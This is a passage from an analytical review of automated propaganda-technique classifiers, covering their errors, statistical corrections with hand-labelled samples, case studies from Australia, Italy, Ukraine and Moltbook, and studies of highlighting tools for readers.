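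The political scientist may also have defined persuasion more broadly than the news annotators did. One ad sentence labelled persuasive is a question about whether the reader lives in certain places, which is hard to match to any common technique. A classifier that had learned the news scheme perfectly would then mislabel some ad sentences even if ads and news articles used identical language.

The topics changed as well, from the pandemic, migration and the war in Ukraine to an Australian election. The 23-point drop therefore reflects the combined effect of a new platform, new topics and a new labelling scheme. To separate these effects, the political scientist could label a few hundred news sentences in the same way as the ads. Researchers could also use data like that of Kmainasi and colleagues, who labelled news sentences and social media posts with the same 23 techniques. They could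 train a classifier on one type of text and test it on the other.

Whatever caused the drop, a small labelled sample from the new platform can be more useful for training than news articles. With only 493 labelled ad sentences, even the support vector machine reached 76%, far above every model trained on news. But the training and test sentences came from the same campaign, so accuracy could fall considerably below 82% at the next election.

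### What the classifier found in the campaign

Meguellati and colleagues used the XLNet model trained on ads to label the remaining ads sentence by sentence. They called an ad highly persuasive if the model labelled at least 80% of its sentences persuasive, and low in persuasion if the model labelled at most 20% that way.

| | High persuasion | Low persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 26,419 (46%) | 7,216 (13%) |
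| Average spending, Australian dollars | 394 | 266 |
| Average impressions | 25,407 | 17,441 |
| Average duration | 11 days | 8 days |
| Peak, compared with the day the election was called | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |

Highly persuasive ads used words such as "vote", "future" and "better", while other ads more often used "local", "support" and "team". Average spending on highly persuasive ads and the number of times people saw them both peaked three days before the vote. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *APD*, present these findings in a dashboard for auditing campaigns.

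Daily spending and impressions were almost perfectly correlated, so highly persuasive ads probably reached more people because advertisers spent more on them. Their larger audience therefore isn't evidence that persuasive wording attracts people.

The classifier's mistakes also affect the comparison. It wrongly labelled about 27% of the neutral test sentences persuasive (20 sentences) and missed about 11% of the persuasive ones (10 sentences). It scored "Have a great day!" 0.91 for persuasion. It also tended to flag statements about the future, such as those with "will reduce". If campaigns made more promises as the vote approached, some of the apparent rise in persuasion could be due to more false alarms.

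The 80% and 20% cut-offs give long ads some protection against errors on single sentences, as Meguellati and colleagues argue, but they don't protect short ads. At the test error rates, a neutral ad with one sentence has a 27% chance of being classed as highly persuasive. An ad with four persuasive sentences is classed that way only if the classifier gets all four right, which happens about 63% of the time if errors are independent. The two groups may therefore differ in length as well as in persuasion.

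### When the message is in the image

The ad study analysed only text, although many of the ads also had pictures. Suppose a party posts a photo of a casino with the caption "Minister Lind's budget office". The caption alone contains no obvious technique, but together with the photo it attacks Lind's reputation.

*Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) measured how many propaganda techniques annotators miss when they see only a meme's text. The researchers collected 950 memes from Facebook on subjects such as politics, vaccines and gender equality. Annotators labelled the text without the image, then labelled the whole meme. The counts below are from the SemEval-2021 competition, which used the same memes.

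| Technique | Memes with the technique, text only | Memes with the technique, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Name calling | 300 | 347 |
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Doubt | 84 | 111 |
| Slogans | 66 | 70 |
| Glittering generalities | 44 | 112 |
| Transfer | – | 95 |
| All 22 techniques | 1,642 | 2,488 |

Loaded language and slogans are almost entirely in the text. Annotators could identify more than half of the smears (attacks on someone's reputation) only when they saw the image. In this scheme, transfer, which associates a person or idea with something the audience already loves or hates, applied only to images. If every label for the text also holds for the whole meme, a perfect text-only classifier would find 66% of the techniques and have a micro-F1 of 0.80.

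This probably overstates the problem for ordinary political posts. Dimitrov and colleagues removed memes in which the text clearly dominated or the picture added little, so the remaining memes depended unusually heavily on their images. A politician's post with a portrait and a long statement would lose much less without its picture.

Giving a model the images didn't solve the problem in 2021. Dimitrov and colleagues scored several models against the labels for the whole meme.

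| Input | Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ResNet-152 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Text | BERT | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Text and image | VisualBERT | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Neither | Always "smears" | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that models need both text and image. The micro-F1 scores support this, but macro-F1 was lower when the image was included. VisualBERT's higher micro-F1 may come mainly from predicting common techniques, such as smears, more often. Based on the counts for all 950 memes, assigning every label to every meme would give a macro-F1 of about 0.18, higher than any of these models scored.

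The competition's results were better, but by less than they seem. The best team scored a micro-F1 of 0.58 on whole memes, while labelling every meme with smears, loaded language and name calling would score about 0.54. On text alone, against the labels for the text, the best team scored 0.59 and the same three labels would score about 0.47. Systems therefore seem to have learned more about the techniques in the words than about those that depended on the picture. The best team's macro-F1 on whole memes was 0.27, clearly above 0.18, so its system had also learned something about the rarer techniques.

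These scores are now mainly of historical interest because current general-purpose models are far better at interpreting a picture together with its caption. The annotators' counts are still relevant because they don't depend on any model. Even a very good text classifier will miss a smear that appears only in the photo.

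## Can the labels support claims about politicians and voters?

Raw counts of machine-made labels are weak evidence about politicians and voters, because a classifier's errors don't necessarily cancel out in a large dataset. The errors can understate a real difference between two parties or create a false one. Researchers can correct for this by labelling a random sample of the posts by hand, but many studies don't.

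### The 2022 Italian election

Antelmi, La Cava and Pera (2024), in *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse*, studied 19 million Italian-language tweets that 618,089 users posted between July and October 2022. They looked for propaganda techniques only in politicians' own posts, about 18,000 tweets from 581 accounts.

Their classifier assigned the label "doubt" most often, followed by loaded language, appeal to values and slogans. Doubt was less common than average among right-wing politicians and more common among those on the centre-left. Lega and Fratelli d'Italia politicians used more slogans than average, and those of Forza Italia, Fratelli d'Italia and Noi moderati did more flag waving.

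The preprint doesn't name the classifier. Antelmi and colleagues write that they adapted the 2019 method of Da San Martino and colleagues, which has a list of 18 techniques. But their results include "appeal to values" and "questioning the reputation", which only joined the list in 2023. So they probably used a model trained on the 23-technique news data from SemEval-2023, which included Italian articles. *Tell Me Who You Are and I Will Predict Your Vulnerability*, an earlier outline of the project by Antelmi, La Cava and Pera, describes a plan to extend the 2019 model to several languages, which fits this guess but doesn't prove it.

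The preprint also reports no accuracy figure for Italian and no manual check of the tweet labels. The best Italian system at SemEval-2023, by Hromadka and colleagues, had a micro-F1 of 0.55 on news paragraphs, and a similar model would probably do worse on tweets.

The preprint shows all the labels for only one tweet, and they give reason for doubt. The tweet's author calls feminists' silence about the veil "revolting", accuses the left of double standards, adds that this is "disgusting", and predicts that Italians will judge them at the election. The classifier assigned seven labels to these three sentences, but loaded language wasn't one of them. It also put appeal to hypocrisy on the first sentence rather than the second, which contains the accusation of double standards. One tweet is too small a sample to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, but a hand check of a few hundred could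 have provided an estimate.

Some errors may depend on the party. The party name "Fratelli d'Italia" (Brothers of Italy) is also the opening line of the national anthem, and "Forza Italia" is also what football fans shout to support the national team. A classifier could easily label a tweet as flag waving just because it contains one of these names. The two parties may also use more patriotic language than others. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace all party names with a neutral placeholder and run the classifier again.

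Antelmi and colleagues also found that the number of politicians' tweets containing a technique peaked just before election day. Politicians probably tweeted more overall then, so the number could have risen even if the share of tweets containing a technique stayed the same.

### What made a voter "vulnerable"?

Antelmi and colleagues claim that swing voters are more vulnerable to propaganda than other voters. They count a user as vulnerable to a technique if the user retweeted a politician's tweet labeled with that technique. But people often retweet what they already believe, so a retweet is poor evidence that the wording persuaded them.

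"Swing voter" doesn't refer to votes either. The researchers grouped users into communities by their retweets and labelled each community with the parties of the politicians in it. Users counted as swing voters if their community's label changed between two periods. Users who moved from a community without politicians to one with politicians also counted. They made up 64% to 83% of the swing voters who had retweeted a labelled tweet before their move, depending on the periods compared.

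The table shows how often swing voters and a similar number of other users retweeted labelled tweets. The brackets give daily averages, based on periods of 56 days before the campaign, 30 during it and 37 after it.

| Periods compared | Swing voters, earlier period | Swing voters, later period | Others, earlier period | Others, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during the campaign | 6,300 (113) | 3,389 (113) | 5,467 (98) | 1,622 (54) |
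| During and after | 24,290 (810) | 18,582 (502) | 15,766 (526) | 5,123 (138) |
| Before and after | 41,332 (738) | 18,419 (498) | 16,157 (289) | 5,204 (141) |

Swing voters retweeted more labelled tweets in every comparison, but the preprint describes no adjustment for how many politicians' tweets each group retweeted overall. Suppose swing voters retweeted 1,000 politicians' tweets, 400 of them labelled, and other users retweeted 500, 200 of them labelled. Swing voters would have twice as many labelled retweets, even though both groups chose labelled tweets 40% of the time. Swing voters quite likely did retweet more politicians' tweets overall, because the other users included people who stayed in communities without any politicians and presumably rarely retweeted them.

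Antelmi and colleagues also report that swing voters retweeted less propaganda after switching than before. For those who switched between the first two periods, the total fell only because the campaign period was shorter, since their daily average was 113 in both periods.

Label errors matter more here than in a count of tweets, because a wrong label on one popular tweet is counted again for each user who retweeted it. The journal version of the study, *Characterizing swing voters in online social media* (Antelmi, 2025), repeats the claim about vulnerability. The preprint's data support only a much narrower claim: users who changed retweet communities retweeted more of the politicians' tweets that a classifier of unknown accuracy had labelled as propaganda.

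### How errors distort totals

The share of posts that a classifier flags depends on its recall and on its false-positive rate, the share of posts without the technique that it flags anyway. The formula is

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Suppose a classifier's recall is 0.5 and its false-positive rate is 5%. Akhynko and colleagues' classifier had about these rates for FUD on Telegram, if its precision and recall were equal.

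| True share | True cases found | False alarms | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |

The 9.5% is close to the true rate only because false alarms happen to offset most of the missed cases. If the two rows represent two parties, one uses the technique twice as often as the other but appears to use it only about one and a half times as often. The measured gap is 4.5 points, while the true gap is 10.

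When the error rates are the same for both parties, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which is 0.45 here. As long as recall is higher than the false-positive rate, these errors can hide a difference but can't create or reverse one.

Error rates that differ between parties are a more serious problem. Suppose two parties both use name calling in 10% of their posts, but one prefers blunt insults and the other prefers irony. If the classifier detects 60% of the blunt party's name calling and 40% of the ironic party's, and wrongly flags 5% of each party's other posts, it will label 10.5% of the blunt party's posts as name calling and 8.5% of the ironic party's. The classifier's errors create the entire two-point gap. Collecting more posts would make the gap look more certain, and with 100,000 posts per party it would be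 highly statistically significant.

Differences in the false-positive rate matter even more for rare techniques, because most posts don't contain the technique. If the rate were 5% for one party and 8% for the other, with the same recall, the false gap between the parties would be 2.7 points.

Errors can also change which techniques appear most common. Suppose 30% of tweets contain loaded language and 15% contain doubt. If the classifier has a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5% for loaded language, it flags loaded language in 18.5% of tweets. If it has a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 12% for doubt, it flags doubt in 20.7%. Doubt then appears more common than loaded language, although it is half as common. Without error rates for each technique, we can't tell whether this happened in the Italian study.

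### Correcting a share

Solving the equation above for the true share gives a correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

For the observed 14%, this is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is correct.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates can change the corrected share a lot. Suppose they check 200 posts that don't use the technique and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10. The estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. If the observed share is 9.5% and recall is 0.5, the corrected share is about 14% at the low end of that interval and about 1% at the high end. If the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the observed share, the formula gives a negative number.

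The correction also needs separate error rates for each group. In the example of the blunt party and the ironic party, using the average recall of 0.5 for both would give corrected shares of 12.2% and 7.8%. This would more than double the measured gap between the parties, even though their true shares are equal.

Error rates from a published test are seldom good enough, because they can change with the platform, topic and period. They might even change during a campaign, as may have happened with the Australian ads.

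### A hand check that left the totals uncorrected

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, checked their labels by hand. They used GPT-4o mini (2024) to label 673,127 posts from Moltbook, a social media platform similar to Reddit on which AI agents write the posts. The model labelled whether each post was propaganda and, separately, whether it was political. Their definition of propaganda required an identifiable rhetorical technique, such as name calling or a slogan, but the model didn't have to output which one. It labelled 6.3% of the posts as propaganda, 2.5% as political and 1.0% as both.

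Two experts then independently labelled 800 of the posts, 400 of them chosen to include both propaganda and other posts. For propaganda, the kappa was 0.66 between the experts, and 0.64 and 0.67 between the model and each expert. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

However, this doesn't show that 6.3% is close to the true share. Jose and colleagues used the model's labels to choose the 400 posts, so that the sample would contain enough propaganda. If the model had flagged half of these posts, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that it disagreed with an expert on about 68 of the 400. If we treat the expert as correct, our estimate of the true share on Moltbook depends heavily on how many of those 68 posts the model had flagged.

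| Disagreements | True share of propaganda |
|---|---|
| All 68 in posts the model flagged | 4% |
| 34 in flagged posts, 34 in unflagged posts | 21% |
| All 68 in posts the model didn't flag | 38% |

Missed cases have such a large effect because the model left 94% of the posts unflagged. The sample includes 200 unflagged posts, so each missed case an expert finds among them adds almost half a percentage point to the estimate. Jose and colleagues could have made this calculation from their expert labels, but they report the uncorrected shares.

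Some of their findings don't depend on an exact total. Political propaganda made up 0.9% of posts in Moltbook's largest community and 82% in a community called "26elections", and classifier errors are very unlikely to produce a difference that large. A smaller difference, between comments, is less certain. The model labelled 22% of comments under propaganda posts as propaganda, and 19% of those under other posts. The p-value is below 0.0001, but it accounts only for chance variation, not labelling errors, and the experts checked posts rather than comments.

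### Combining hand labels with machine labels

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more general correction called design-based supervised learning. In their simulation, the 95% confidence intervals from a regression without a correction contained the true value only 40% of the time, even when 90% of the machine labels were correct.

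Their method starts with a random sample of the posts under study, which experts label by hand. The researchers must know each post's chance of selection, and no post may have a chance of zero. A model then learns to predict the expert's label from the machine label and other information, such as the party and date. Each post gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g).

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the expert's label, π is the post's chance of selection, and R is 1 if an expert labelled the post and 0 otherwise. Every post starts with its predicted label, and posts in the sample also get a correction for the prediction error. The correction is multiplied by 1/π because each sampled post represents many that no expert labelled.

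In the simplest case, g is the machine label. For example, a party has posted 10,000 tweets, and a classifier with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 1,400 of them for a technique. Experts label a random 500 of the 10,000, so π is 0.05 and 1/π is 20. They find 50 cases that the classifier missed and 20 false alarms. Each missed case adds 20 to the total and each false alarm subtracts 20, so the corrected total is 1,400 + 1,000 − 400 = 2,000 tweets, or 20% of the party's tweets.

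This calculation allows the classifier's error rates to differ between parties and topics, because the sample comes from the tweets being counted. Egami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method gives valid confidence intervals however biased the machine labels are. Older corrections based on a hand-labelled sample need extra assumptions to give valid intervals. In tests on 18 datasets, the method had low bias and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

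Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. For a simple share, its basic version is the calculation above, which adjusts the machine's total by the average error in the hand-labelled sample. The full version of design-based supervised learning improves the predictions first and can also handle samples in which some posts were more likely to be selected than others.

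Neither method can make a poor classifier very informative. In the example, the 500 hand labels alone give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Adding the machine labels reduces it to 3.2, or to 3.0 if g is a better prediction than the raw label. A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2% would reduce it to 1.7.

Measuring small differences between parties therefore takes a lot of hand labelling. If two parties each use a technique in roughly 10% of their posts, measuring the gap to within two percentage points takes about 1,700 hand labels per party, or about 1,400 when combined with the classifier above. For the Italian study, labelling 500 tweets from the right and 500 from the centre-left would have covered less than 6% of the politicians' tweets. For a technique found in 20% of tweets, that would have been enough to detect a gap of about five points,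 but not a gap of two.

### How often do label errors change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one set of labels, machine or human, showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

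The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Each figure averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where there is a real difference and one for hypotheses where there isn't. Always concluding that there is no difference would also give a 50% error rate by this measure, so the smallest models did no better than ignoring the texts. Even when the machine labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

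Better models had lower error rates, and the newest one tested is from 2025, so current models would probably do better. But none of the 37 tasks involved propaganda techniques, which may be harder than most of them. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and a study of real posts can't do that. Their definition of a wrong conclusion is strict, though. A p-value of 0.04 from the human labels and 0.06 from the machine labels counts as an error, although the two results are nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common close to the significance threshold, where the rate was nearly 70%.

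The term "LLM hacking" covers both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation, in which a researcher tries models and prompts until one gives the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A few false positives are to be expected, because each task had at least 90 combinations, but a researcher could report just one false positive and readers couldn't tell that other combinations had been tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

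They also tested ways of using hand labels. With 100 hand labels and no machine labels, a false difference appeared about 10% of the time. Adding machine labels without a correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false differences down to the expected rate, but they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Even a correction that works properly will miss many real differences when labels are poor, because the margin of error is then too wide for small differences to stand out. For a study that accuses one party of using more propaganda than another, missing a real difference is usually less harmful than reporting a false one.

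### Using labels to find posts worth reading

A classifier can also help researchers find examples to read and judge for themselves. Chatterjee, Bajt and colleagues (2024) used one partly for this purpose in *The "Right" Discourse on Migration*, a study of 6,472 British and 11,761 French tweets about migration, mostly from right-wing and far-right parties and politicians. They trained the classifier on the text of memes. Its F1 on English memes was 0.62, with partial credit for choosing the right group of techniques.

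Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong, but consider the classifier valuable for finding examples to analyse closely. This is reasonable. The classifier labelled about 600 of the 6,472 British tweets (9.4%) as loaded language. Even if half of those labels were wrong, a researcher could find about 300 real examples by reading only those 600 tweets. Raza (2025), in *Detecting Propaganda in Ukraine-Russia War Tweets by Politicians*, built a web tool for the same purpose. It lets users filter politicians' tweets by label and read the results.

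But Chatterjee and colleagues also report shares for each technique, and those have the same problems as the Italian figures. The classifier found personal attacks in 19% of the British tweets and 15% of the French ones. Even if the true share were 26% in both countries, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% would produce this gap if its recall were 0.60 in English and 0.45 in French. The researchers expect the classifier's score to drop by up to 10% in languages it wasn't trained on. A drop of that size in recall would explain only part of the gap, but they didn't measure recall on either set of tweets.

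By reading the flagged posts, researchers can remove false alarms but can't find the cases the classifier missed. If a classifier recognises open insults but not irony, a researcher who reads only the posts it flags will conclude that far-right politicians rarely use irony. Reading a random sample of unflagged posts too would help prevent this.

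## What does a flag on a single post tell a reader or moderator?

A correct flag shows only that a post uses a certain rhetorical device, and honest campaigners routinely use the same devices. For a rare technique, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is fairly good. Researchers can correct their total counts with a hand-labelled sample, but this doesn't show whether the flag on any one post is right.

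### How often is a flag right?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts use a technique, and a classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 5%. It finds 30 of the 50 cases and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950 posts. Only 30 of the roughly 78 flags are right, a precision of 39%.

If p is the share of posts with the technique, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

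The table applies this formula to the same classifier on four sets of 1,000 posts.

| Posts with the technique | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 12 | 20% |
| 50 | 78 | 30 | 39% |
| 200 | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| 500 | 325 | 300 | 92% |

A flag is therefore more reliable on a channel where the technique is common, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same across channels, which they often don't. Texty's classifier for Ukrainian Telegram posts wrongly flagged about 19% of the non-manipulative posts in its test set, by the estimate in an earlier section. But *Carousel of Emotions* reports that it flagged fewer than 2% of all posts on the channel of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. Its false-positive rate on Suspilne's sober news items must have been far below 19%, and it was presumably above 19% on some livelier channels. Precision measured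 on a mixed test set can therefore be badly wrong for any single channel.

Tools that check for many techniques at once raise more false alarms per post. If each of 23 techniques has a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, a post with no propaganda technique has a 21% chance of getting at least one flag. At 5% per technique, the chance is 69%.

Whether a precision of 39% is good enough depends on how people use the flags. A moderator who reads the 78 flagged posts would find 30 that contain the technique, compared with about four in 78 posts picked at random. But if a platform automatically hid every flagged post, 48 of the 78 hidden posts would not contain the technique. A stricter threshold might lower recall to 0.3 and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The classifier would then flag about 20 posts, of which about 15 would contain the technique, but it would miss 35 of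 the 50 cases.

### Is a correct flag evidence of propaganda?

A classifier that labels "Fund care, not cuts!" as a slogan is correct whether a union, an opposition party, a charity or a foreign influence campaign posted it. Slogans, appeals to values and loaded language are ordinary in democratic politics.

*PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) used five language models to detect the six broad groups of techniques in news articles and social media posts. On average, the models found at least one group in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. At those rates, if 10% of all texts are disinformation, a flagged text has about a 12% chance of being disinformation. Calls, the group that includes slogans, and justification, which includes appeals to values, were about equally common in both kinds of text. Some of the flags on credible texts may be false alarms,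 but a reader would see those too.

Some researchers treat techniques as evidence of propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues argued in 2019 that propaganda works through techniques, so detecting them allows a closer analysis than judging a whole article at once. In *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020), Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues add that propaganda campaigns need to go unnoticed, so exposing them should make them less effective. This is a reasonable argument for studying an outlet that uses the same techniques in hundreds of articles, but it is much weaker for a single post, because someone could post a slogan for almost any reason.

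Others hold that whether something is propaganda depends on its intent, source and coordination. The same survey supports much of this view. According to the survey, a program can find rhetorical techniques directly in a text, but identifying the intent behind a campaign requires other evidence, such as the accounts that spread it. Early systems assessed each account separately, while newer ones look for groups of accounts that are unusually closely connected or retweet in the same patterns. If 300 new accounts post "Fund care, not cuts!" within a minute, the timing is far better evidence of a covert campaign than the wording. A text classifier would give those posts the same label as an identical post from a nurse who wrote the slogan herself.

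Coordination isn't proof either, since a union can openly ask its members to post the same slogan. Intent doesn't clearly separate propaganda from ordinary campaigning. The classic definition of propaganda, deliberate influence toward predetermined ends, fits nearly every election post, so a moderator who removed everything that met it would have to remove most of an election campaign. Propaganda can also be true, harmless or even good, according to the survey, which gives Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the UN as an example of a good cause.

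A third position is that tools should use only the term "persuasion". RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, published an opinion article pointing out that calling something propaganda can itself be name calling. In *Automatic propaganda detection*, a University of Sussex thesis on English and Arabic texts, Fouad (2025) distinguishes propaganda from persuasion to make labels more consistent and help developers act responsibly in sensitive political settings. Fouad also recommends scoring classifiers on whole sentences instead of exact spans, which suits tools that highlight sentences for readers.

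Developers often blur the boundary between propaganda and persuasion. For example, the Qatari research project Tanbih titles its page *Propaganda / Persuasion Techniques Detection*. According to the page, people who look for propaganda by hand typically identify the techniques first and then analyse the content, context and sources. A technique classifier does only the first step.

Sahitaj and colleagues' language model labelled one text with thought-terminating clichés, a red herring and loaded language, but the researchers found no clear manipulative intent in it. Another text looked like propaganda but seemed to be an analysis of a popular narrative, or an ironic comment on it. Labels such as "loaded language" could still be correct for texts like these, even though calling them propaganda would probably be wrong.

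The term "persuasion" best fits what a text classifier can establish, since even human annotators agreed poorly on what writers of war tweets wanted to achieve. A tool can name the technique and mark the words without calling the post propaganda. Even then, readers may still take labels such as "manipulative wording" or "attack on reputation" as accusations.

### Which manipulation is acceptable in wartime?

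The Ukrainian Telegram project had to deal with this problem directly. Kyslyi and colleagues report that Texty asked its focus group which manipulation might be acceptable during active fighting. That question is as much political as linguistic.

Texty's journalists don't think a flag means that a post is bad. They see nothing wrong with being happy about Olympic medals, and they don't expect an assault brigade to describe its battles without emotion. *Carousel of Emotions* explains that Ukrainians often use good news to mobilise one another, and one of its examples includes the greeting "Let's start the day with positive news!" Texty still kept euphoria on its list of techniques because constant excitement can lead to despair when events turn out badly.

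FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) is just as difficult. A newsroom has good reason to track it because Russian propaganda often uses it, but the same flag on a platform could discourage legitimate questions about mobilisation or the country's heating supply.

Texty ran its classifier on popular news and politics channels and reported what share of each channel's summer 2024 posts contained at least one technique.

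| Channel | Description | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspilne | Ukraine's public broadcaster | under 2% |
| Politika Strany | Channel of a pro-Russian outlet blocked in Ukraine | 20% |
| Trukha | Popular Ukrainian news channel | about 45% |
| Rezident | Russian channel that claims to be Ukrainian | 90% |

A moderator who removed every channel above 40% would remove Trukha along with Rezident and keep Politika Strany. Texty warns that Politika Strany's restrained language doesn't make it a more reliable source. Propagandists can avoid this kind of flag by writing calmly.

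### Tools for readers and journalists

The verification assistant described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) is probably the most widely distributed tool of this kind. It is part of a browser plugin with over 140,000 users, but the plugin has many other functions, and some users may never look at the technique labels.

The classifier has an average micro-F1 of 0.42 and macro-F1 of 0.24. If precision and recall are equal, nearly six in ten of the labels it puts on sentences are wrong, and for the average technique about three in four are wrong. Raising the threshold with the tool's slider should help, but a confidence score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean a label has an 80% chance of being right. To choose a sensible threshold, users would need to know the precision at each setting, ideally for each technique and language.

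The developers met regularly with journalists and fact-checkers and, after their feedback, added pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures. They also surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who gave the assistant an average satisfaction score of 3.56 out of 5. That score covers the whole assistant, including its searches for known fakes, so it isn't evidence that the technique labels help anyone judge a text.

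*Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that combines a small classifier with a large language model. The classifier runs on the user's computer and estimates the probability that each sentence contains propaganda. Sentences at 0.50 or above go to the language model, GPT-5.2 by default, which names the technique and explains its choice. The tool sends five to eight sentences from a typical 40-sentence article, so it costs much less to run than one that sends the whole article.

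The tool highlights a sentence in yellow if the classifier's probability is between 0.50 and 0.75, and in red if it is higher. The overview screen calls these sentences "mild" and "severe", and all others "safe". These labels are misleading because the probability measures how confident the classifier is, not how manipulative the sentence is. The tool could therefore label an easily recognised mild insult "severe" and a dangerous lie in neutral language "safe".

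A sentence also keeps its highlight colour when the language model finds no technique in it. Kimmeth and colleagues chose this so that an unclear answer from the language model never removes a highlight. But finding no technique is also evidence that the sentence isn't propaganda. Suppose the classifier gives a sentence a 60% chance of containing propaganda, and the language model finds no technique in 40% of sentences that contain propaganda and 80% of those that don't. If it finds none in this sentence, the chance falls to 43%, below the tool's threshold. Kimmeth and colleagues haven't yet tested the tool with users, but plan to.

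*Decoding the news* (MBZUAI, 2024) describes FRAPPE, a website from the Abu Dhabi university and its partners. It mainly shows totals for how often news outlets and countries use 23 techniques, based on more than two million articles, but it can also analyse a single article that a user submits. The researchers trained its classifier on about 1,600 articles in six languages, but it processes articles in 100, and nothing suggests that it is equally accurate in all of them. The country comparisons are open to the same errors as the totals in the previous section. MBZUAI also notes that persuasive language isn't necessarily bad.

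There appears to be no public record of a large social media platform removing or demoting posts because a classifier found a propaganda technique in them.

### Do highlights make readers more critical?

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser tool that uses GPT-4o to highlight 14 propaganda techniques in news articles. The study randomly assigned 506 native English speakers, recruited online, to five groups.

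| Group | Article 1 | Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control (100 people) | Not read | Read without help |
| Definitions (103) | Not read | Read after an overview of the 14 techniques |
| Highlights and explanations (102) | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |
| Highlights and background information (101) | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |
| All three features (100) | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |

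After each article, participants filled in questionnaires about how they had thought while reading. All three tool groups reported more critical thinking than the control group after the first article, which they read with the tool. The difference was clearest for the group with all three features (p < 0.001) and barely significant for the group without explanations (p = 0.048). When the tool groups read the second article without the tool, their scores dropped and no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

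Hoferer and colleagues conclude that the tool helps only while people use it, but their first comparison is between people who read Article 1 with the tool and people who read Article 2 without it. The articles were similar in length and difficulty, but Article 1 may have given readers more to think about, which could produce both the higher scores and the later drop even if the highlights had no effect. A group that read Article 1 without the tool would have settled this. Some of the effect is probably real, because the earlier experiment that Hoferer and colleagues set out to replicate, by Zavolokina and colleagues (2024), also found a benefit during use.

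Even then, the extra effort of using the tool, rather than the highlights, might have raised the scores. As Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge, people with the tool had to click, read explanations and spend more effort on the article. Random highlights with plausible explanations might have raised the scores too.

People who used the tool felt more aware of propaganda but weren't significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. Readers who become more confident without becoming more accurate could end up worse off, especially if many of the highlights are wrong.

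A week later, 424 of the participants read a third article without the tool. The group that had seen highlights and background information scored higher than the control group (p = 0.033), but no other difference between groups was significant. Five groups allow ten comparisons, so one result like this could easily be chance. The experiment gives little reason to expect a lasting benefit from a single use, and it didn't test regular use over months.

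Jones has since released what appears to be a public version of the tool, and warns users in *Apollolytics* that it may flag content in error. The Firefox version had ten users in mid-2026.

Smaller studies point to other risks. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, tested a browser extension that highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests searches and asks the reader questions. The 18 participants became more attentive to the comments but more cynical about them. Lim and colleagues worry about the implied truth effect, in which readers assume text without a highlight is true. They also cite an experiment in which people adopted an AI system's credibility ratings even when their own judgement had been right and the system's was wrong.

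Users were told that the extension's fallacy detection was 84% accurate on average. That warning is better than none, but the figure doesn't show how many of the highlights are right. In the example of 1,000 posts, the classifier labels about 93% of the posts correctly, but most of its flags are wrong.

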